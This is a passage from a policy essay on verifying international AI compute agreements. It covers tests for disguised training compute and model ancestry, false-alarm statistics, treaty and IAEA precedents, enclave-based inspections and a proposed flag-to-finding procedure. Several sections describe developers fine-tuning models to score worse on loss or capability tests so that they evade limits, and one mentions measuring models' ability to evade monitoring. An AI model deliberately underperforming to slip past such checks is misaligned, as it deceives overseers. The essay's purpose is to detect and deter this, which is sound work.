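NVIDIA openly built some of its Nemotron models from Alibaba's Qwen models, some from Meta's Llama, and some from its own weights. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied the Nemotron models with Cisco's tool and a method from the company VAIL that compares models' outputs. For each Nemotron model, they calculated what share of the most similar models in a catalogue were Qwen models. They used the nearest 15 of 184 models for Cisco's method and the nearest 100 of 1,159 for VAIL's.

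| Documented source of the weights | Qwen share, Cisco: average (range) | Qwen share, VAIL: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 0.0% (0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| Whole catalogue, for comparison | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. Chang and colleagues also randomly reassigned the models to groups 100,000 times. For each method, at most one reassignment showed that order as clearly as the real groups did (p = 0.00001 and 0.00002).

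Those p-values apply to groups of models and would not help anyone accuse a single developer. Under Cisco's method, the models built from Qwen and those built from NVIDIA's own weights both range from 7% to 33%. Any cut-off that caught all the Qwen descendants would therefore also flag every model built from NVIDIA's own weights. Chang and colleagues designed the study to look for patterns across families, and they do not use the shares to label individual models.

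VAIL's figures also show how a developer who truthfully declared a new initialization could fail a behavioural screen. Models with NVIDIA's own weights had more Qwen neighbours than the catalogue average. NVIDIA has said it uses Qwen models to write some of its training data, which might explain the resemblance, although Chang and colleagues can't rule out chance or differences in the catalogues.

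Chang and colleagues say that similarity can justify further questions but does not prove descent. As proof, they require official documentation, verification of the checkpoints, or an authoritative analysis by a third party. Screening under those rules is much safer for honest developers. If the screen wrongly selected 5% of the 198 honest models, the verifier would have about ten to examine more closely, and the gate and up test could probably clear them all.

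### Counting false alarms for a disguise

Clearing a model suspected of disguise would be harder, because there is no equally precise follow-up test. All the false alarm rates above concern ancestry or backdoors, but the verifier needs to know how often honest models with ordinary fine-tunes would look disguised.

The experiment proposed earlier, in which judges try to tell disguised models from honest ones, would give a first estimate of the false alarm rate. Each round includes 20 honest models. Even if the judges cleared all 20, the upper limit on the rate would still be 14%, or as many as 28 false accusations among 198 honest models.

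To lower the upper limit on the false-accusation rate to 1%, the judges would have to clear about 300 honest models without a mistake. If each model took 1.2 × 10^20 operations to train, like the smaller models in that experiment, all 300 would take 3.6 × 10^22, or 0.4% of a single 10^25-operation run. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000, the rate at which a single flag would be right 99% of the time, would require about 30,000 models, and training them would take more than a third of the operations in such a run.

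The number of training recipes matters as well as the number of models. Three hundred models trained with ten recipes are closer to ten independent cases than to three hundred, because models that share a recipe, like descendants of one root, don't count separately. They would provide little evidence of how often an honest developer who uses an eleventh recipe would be accused.

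## Could signs of tampering count as evidence under an AI agreement?

A test that sometimes flags honest developers can still be useful, depending on how the verifier uses a flag. The verifier could treat it as a reason to ask questions, grounds for a further inspection, or proof of a violation. Answering questions takes an honest developer a few days' work, but a false finding of a violation might stop it from selling its model. The verifier therefore needs far stronger evidence to declare a violation than to ask questions.

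A simple calculation shows how much stronger. Let p be the probability that a flagged model is disguised, B the benefit of acting if it is, and C the harm of acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

or, in other words, when the odds p/(1 − p) exceed C/B. Starting from the earlier odds of 1 to 99, a finding needs the likelihood ratio in the last column. The values of C/B are only illustrations.

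| Use of the finding | C/B | Probability of disguise needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a question | 1/50 | 2% | 2 |
| Further inspection | 1/4 | 20% | 25 |
| Verdict of violation | 99 | 99% | 9,800 |

Bulut's backdoor test has a likelihood ratio of about 39. A test that did as well on disguises would be strong enough to justify an inspection but far too weak to support a verdict. The cosine similarity of 0.99 in the Solar Open dispute had a ratio of about 1, because an unrelated model scored just as high, so it didn't justify even asking a question.

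No test of compute signals is likely to reach a ratio of 9,800 soon, since proving it would take tens of thousands of honest models. But a few findings are strong enough because they contradict a specific statement by the developer. Examples are a hash that doesn't match the declared model, and a gate and up score below one in a billion against a model declared unrelated. Either would show that the declaration is false, though not why.

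### Concealment as a breach

Arms control has a precedent for treating concealment as a violation without proving what it hides. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 and checked each other's compliance mostly by satellite. Article XII let each side use these "national technical means" and barred the other from interfering with them. It also banned deliberate concealment that impedes verification, according to NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit. If one side hid a radar site under a cover, the other could object to the cover without proving that the radar was illegal.

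The complaint still had to be about deliberate concealment, and ordinary work can look like deliberate concealment. A companion agreement on offensive missiles, signed the same day, had the same clause. American crews put shelters over Minuteman missile silos to keep out the weather during construction and modernization. Soviet representatives objected that the shelters hid the work from their satellites, and the United States eventually reduced the shelters' size by about half. The two governments settled such matters privately in a Standing Consultative Commission, which, according to NTI, handled ambiguous situations as well as compliance issues.

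Ordinary fine-tuning is like the shelters in that it changes what a verifier can see, usually for an innocent purpose. Article XII allowed for such activity by not requiring either side to change its existing construction and overhaul practices.

### Broken seals and a suspicious sample

Nuclear safeguards depend less on motive. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons, puts seals on containers and equipment. If a seal is broken, inspectors can no longer assume the contents are unchanged, so they measure the material again. The break doesn't prove that anyone took anything, since a careless forklift driver could have caused it. The IAEA treats a broken seal as an anomaly, which is an unusual condition that diversion might cause or that stops the agency from concluding that no diversion occurred.

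Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, also from 1972, the agency can seek a special inspection if the state's explanations and routine inspections don't give it enough information. If it still can't verify that no nuclear material was diverted, its board can report the state to the UN Security Council without having to show that the state diverted any.

North Korea went through all these stages in 1992 and 1993. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch in 1990. Separation removes an element called americium, which then builds up again as some of the plutonium decays, so inspectors can date the separation from the amount of americium in a sample. Their samples indicated several batches in different years. The IAEA asked for an explanation and found it inadequate, then asked to inspect two undeclared sites. North Korea refused. In April 1993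 the IAEA's board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

The sample played the same role as a compute signal that contradicts a declared training history. It led to questions and then to an inspection request, and the finding came after that request was refused. But an AI verifier would have weaker evidence, because americium builds up at a rate that no plant operator can change, while the relation between loss and training compute depends on the developer's data, learning rate and cooldown.

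### A clause about undeclared changes

An AI agreement could go further than Article XII by leaving out the word "deliberate". The developer would have two duties:

1. List every round of training and every direct edit to the weights, from the random initialization to the declared model.
2. Make no change to the declared model between publishing its hash and the end of the verifier's tests.

Breaking either duty would be a violation, whatever the reason. The verifier would only have to show that the declared steps don't lead to the declared weights, which it could check with reruns and hashes. It would no longer have to prove that a fine-tune was meant to make 10^25 operations look like 10^24. The first duty has to cover training from the initialization onward, because otherwise a developer could apply the disguise first and begin the list of steps afterwards.

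Most of the changes on the list would be routine, so the agreement should require notice rather than permission. It can't simply exempt small fine-tunes. The disguise itself is so short that any useful exemption by size would cover it. These rules might work:

| Change to the model | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Assistant training or reinforcement learning | Log it, publish hashes from before and after, and keep the data and code |
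| Coarser rounding, or reordering units for speed | Log it and keep the conversion program |
| Removing hazardous knowledge | Log it and keep the earlier checkpoint for testing |
| Fine-tuning by customers who download the model | Nothing |

Removing hazardous knowledge needs its own rule because it leaves signs very like those of a disguise, and an agreement might require it. Storing the checkpoints would take little space. A 70-billion-parameter checkpoint at 16 bits per weight takes up 140 gigabytes, so the checkpoints for 20 stages would need less than 3 terabytes.

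A developer can get around the clause the same way it can get around the reruns, by logging the disguising data as part of an ordinary fine-tune. The agreement should therefore let the verifier measure compute signals on any logged checkpoint, including the one from before that fine-tune.

Honest developers will also forget to record some steps, such as averaging two checkpoints. A developer who corrects the list within a fixed period, with a correction that reproduces the weights, shouldn't face the penalty for exceeding a compute limit.

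### What the verification studies rely on

None of the main studies of verification relies mainly on signs of tampering in the weights. Scher and Thiergart start with the chips. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier repeats some of the registered work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart admit that most of their mechanisms need years of research, but say that physical inspections can often substitute for the missing technology.

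*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. The paper estimates that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance alone. According to the paper, it would probably still be possible to get around the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress, but whistleblower programs could start fairly soon.

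In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues reached a similar view in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can easily spread a training run over many small data centres. They propose special verification hardware in data centres, plus a jointly verified data centre that runs calculations on secret material. They think rules on data-centre computation can't be verified today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. They mention model registries and "model fingerprint attestation" only in an appendix on other mechanisms.

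Erben and colleagues, writing for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, rely mainly on the developer's own figures, so their checks can't expose fraud.

This emphasis makes sense, because working chip records would expose a long secret run no matter what the developer later did to the weights. The records could easily miss the short fine-tune that disguises the run. Such a fine-tune also falls far outside the scope of *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which covers only uses of thousands of chips for several months.

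Inspecting weights is most useful where chip records are missing or incomplete. An agreement signed next year would apply to models that developers trained before anyone installed a cable tap, and monitoring would be incomplete for years while engineers built the hardware. Some states may also have uncounted chips. In these cases, the weights may be the only physical evidence the verifier has.

A flag would also help the people-based layers by giving interviewers specific questions to ask. If an interviewer asks whether anything improper happened during training, staff will probably say no. It is harder to dodge a question about which job ran in the last week before the handover and why the loss went up. Somebody at the company knows the answer, because a disguise needs engineers to design and run it.

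### Testing a model without taking a copy

All this assumes that the verifier can examine the weights. States and companies guard weights closely because a copy would let a rival use the model without paying to train it. Harack and colleagues call this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff and describe it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

One way round it is to bring the test to the model. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, which keeps a program and its data hidden from everyone else, including the owner of the computer. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 digest of the report by Scher and Thiergart, names NVIDIA's Confidential Computing as an existing example. An inspection could work like this:

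1. Both sides read the test program, agree on it and publish its hash.
2. The enclave loads the program and the declared model, computes a hash of the weights, and compares it with the one the developer published.
3. The enclave runs the tests and signs a short statement with the two hashes and the result.
4. Enclaves on the developer's public servers sign the hash of the model they are running, and the verifier compares it with the tested one.

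The last step stops the developer from testing one model and selling another. MIRI notes that such a comparison could catch a developer submitting a weaker model for evaluation. Companies often serve a copy with more coarsely rounded weights, which would have a different hash, so the enclave could apply the logged conversion program to the tested weights and hash the result. Some public servers may have no enclave, so the verifier could also buy ordinary access to the model and check that its answers fit the tested weights.

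Most of the tests described so far could run inside an enclave. The gate and up test needs two sets of weights, perhaps from rival companies, and an enclave would let them run it without showing each other their weights. A relearning test on a billion tokens would take about five hours on 64 H100 chips at 35% of their peak speed. Repeating a declared billion-token fine-tune 99 times would take about three weeks, so the verifier might do that only after a model has been flagged.

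The enclave should release as little information as possible. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter model contain about 10^12 bits, and a pass-or-fail result reveals one bit. A loss figure reveals only a few more, but companies consider that information sensitive. Pachocki writes that OpenAI thought carefully before publishing its own perplexity figures, because they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. The enclave could therefore report only whether the loss fits the declared compute.

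A bare "fail" is hard to contest, though. An accused developer will want to know which test failed and by how much, and whether the test program had a bug. The enclave could keep an encrypted log that can be decrypted only if both sides agree or an appeal body orders it.

Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state. A government that could extract an enclave's signing key could forge the whole statement. For agreements between major powers, the jointly verified data centre looks safer, even though the developer would have to send encrypted weights to a building it doesn't control.

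### The proposal to limit perplexity

These questions became more pressing in November 2026, when Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would pause at each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass a concrete milestone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up.

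Under such a limit, a developer would want its model to look worse at predicting text than it is. A developer hiding training compute wants the same thing, and a similar fine-tune could serve both purposes.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarizes. First, loss doesn't capture progress from reinforcement learning. Second, a limit on loss would push companies toward that kind of training, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misbehaving models. Third, a developer could avoid the limit, with almost no downside, by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.

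Loss can be a poor guide to a model's capability, which also affects how a verifier should read an altered score. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a lower overall capability score (137 compared with 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. A company in that position might think the rule was absurd and feel justified in adjusting its loss. An agreement will face more tampering if the property it limits is a poor guide to the danger.

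凤凰网 reports that Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Using more measures would make a limit harder to evade. But a developer could train a model to do badly on capability tests too, so any limit based on such tests needs a way to distinguish a weak model from one trained to score poorly.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors might do that for perplexity by reading the pretraining code, looking through the datasets, and possibly running a training pass that tries to bring out any ability the company had hidden. This is close to the relearning test, but importantly, auditors would also examine records. Larsen and colleagues aren't sure that anyone could define gaming in general, because a company might have legitimate reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once or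 to change how it divides text into tokens, and either could worsen the score.

Requiring companies to declare changes in advance avoids part of that problem. Suppose a company switches to training models that predict several tokens at once. If it declares the switch, the auditors can train small models both ways and correct the score for the difference. Failing to declare it breaks the agreement, so nobody has to decide whether the company was trying to game the measure.

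Both proposals are still voluntary. Kaplan describes each company adopting the common limits individually. Larsen and colleagues support the idea only if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and they point out that Pachocki doesn't name one. Without a judge, people can only argue publicly about a sign of tampering.

### The case for and against

The best reason to use this evidence is to deter cheating. The covert adversary that Shavit describes cheats only if it expects to look compliant afterwards. If a developer would lose ten times as much by getting caught as it would gain by cheating undetected, then more than a one-in-eleven chance of detection means it should expect to lose by cheating. A test can therefore be far too weak to prove a violation and still deter developers, as long as a flag leads to an inspection that can establish whether they cheated.

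The tests are also cheap, and their mistakes are unlikely to coincide with mistakes in the chip records.

There are also strong arguments against counting signs of tampering as evidence. A government that wanted to reject a finding could fairly say that nobody had ever tried the method on an actual disguise. And a clean result might reassure people too much, since it wouldn't rule out distillation from a secret model.

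Allowing inspections on the basis of a weak flag is also politically dangerous, because some states will look for such flags to gain access to a rival's data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends, mainly for hardware controls, that several parties be required to approve any enforcement action. The same rule would suit inspections.

On balance, statistical signs of disguise are good enough to justify questions, and would justify inspections once the methods for finding them have been tested on known disguises. A verdict should also require more definite evidence, such as a contradicted hash or family tree, or a failed rerun that rounding can't explain. If a developer refuses to let anyone look, the parties to the agreement can respond to the refusal itself, as the IAEA's board did.

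### From flag to finding

The procedure below is the author's own synthesis. The order of its steps comes from nuclear safeguards, and its tests come from the experiments described in earlier sections. Nobody has tried the whole procedure.

1. The developer files the model's family tree, the list of training stages and the hashes before it knows which tests the verifier will run.
2. The two sides draw tests at random, and an enclave or a jointly verified data centre runs them. The agreement fixes the threshold for a flag in advance.
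3. After a flag, the verifier confirms the hash and repeats the test on fresh text. If the second result is normal, the matter ends there.
4. The verifier privately sends the developer the result and the method. The developer has 30 days to explain the result or correct its list.
5. The verifier tests the explanation. If the developer says that conversation training raised the loss, the verifier reruns that stage from the logged checkpoint. The explanation fails if the reruns raise the loss by much less than the developer's own training did.
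6. If several parties to the agreement approve, inspectors visit the developer. They compare the chip records with the list of stages, collect any snapshots and interview the engineers who ran the last jobs.
7. A panel that didn't carry out the tests chooses one of the findings in the table.
8. The developer can appeal, and an expert whom both sides accept then opens the encrypted log and repeats the tests on the same weights.

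| Finding | What the panel needs | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Explained | A rerun or record that accounts for the flag | The verifier adds the model to its honest examples |
| Undeclared modification | A contradicted hash or family tree, or a failed rerun that rounding can't explain | A penalty for the false declaration, with no need to prove a motive |
| Compute limit exceeded | Evidence of the compute itself, such as chip records or a parent known to have used 10^25 operations | The full penalty under the agreement |
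| Unable to verify | The developer withheld a checkpoint, a record or access | The model counts as over the limit until the developer shows otherwise |
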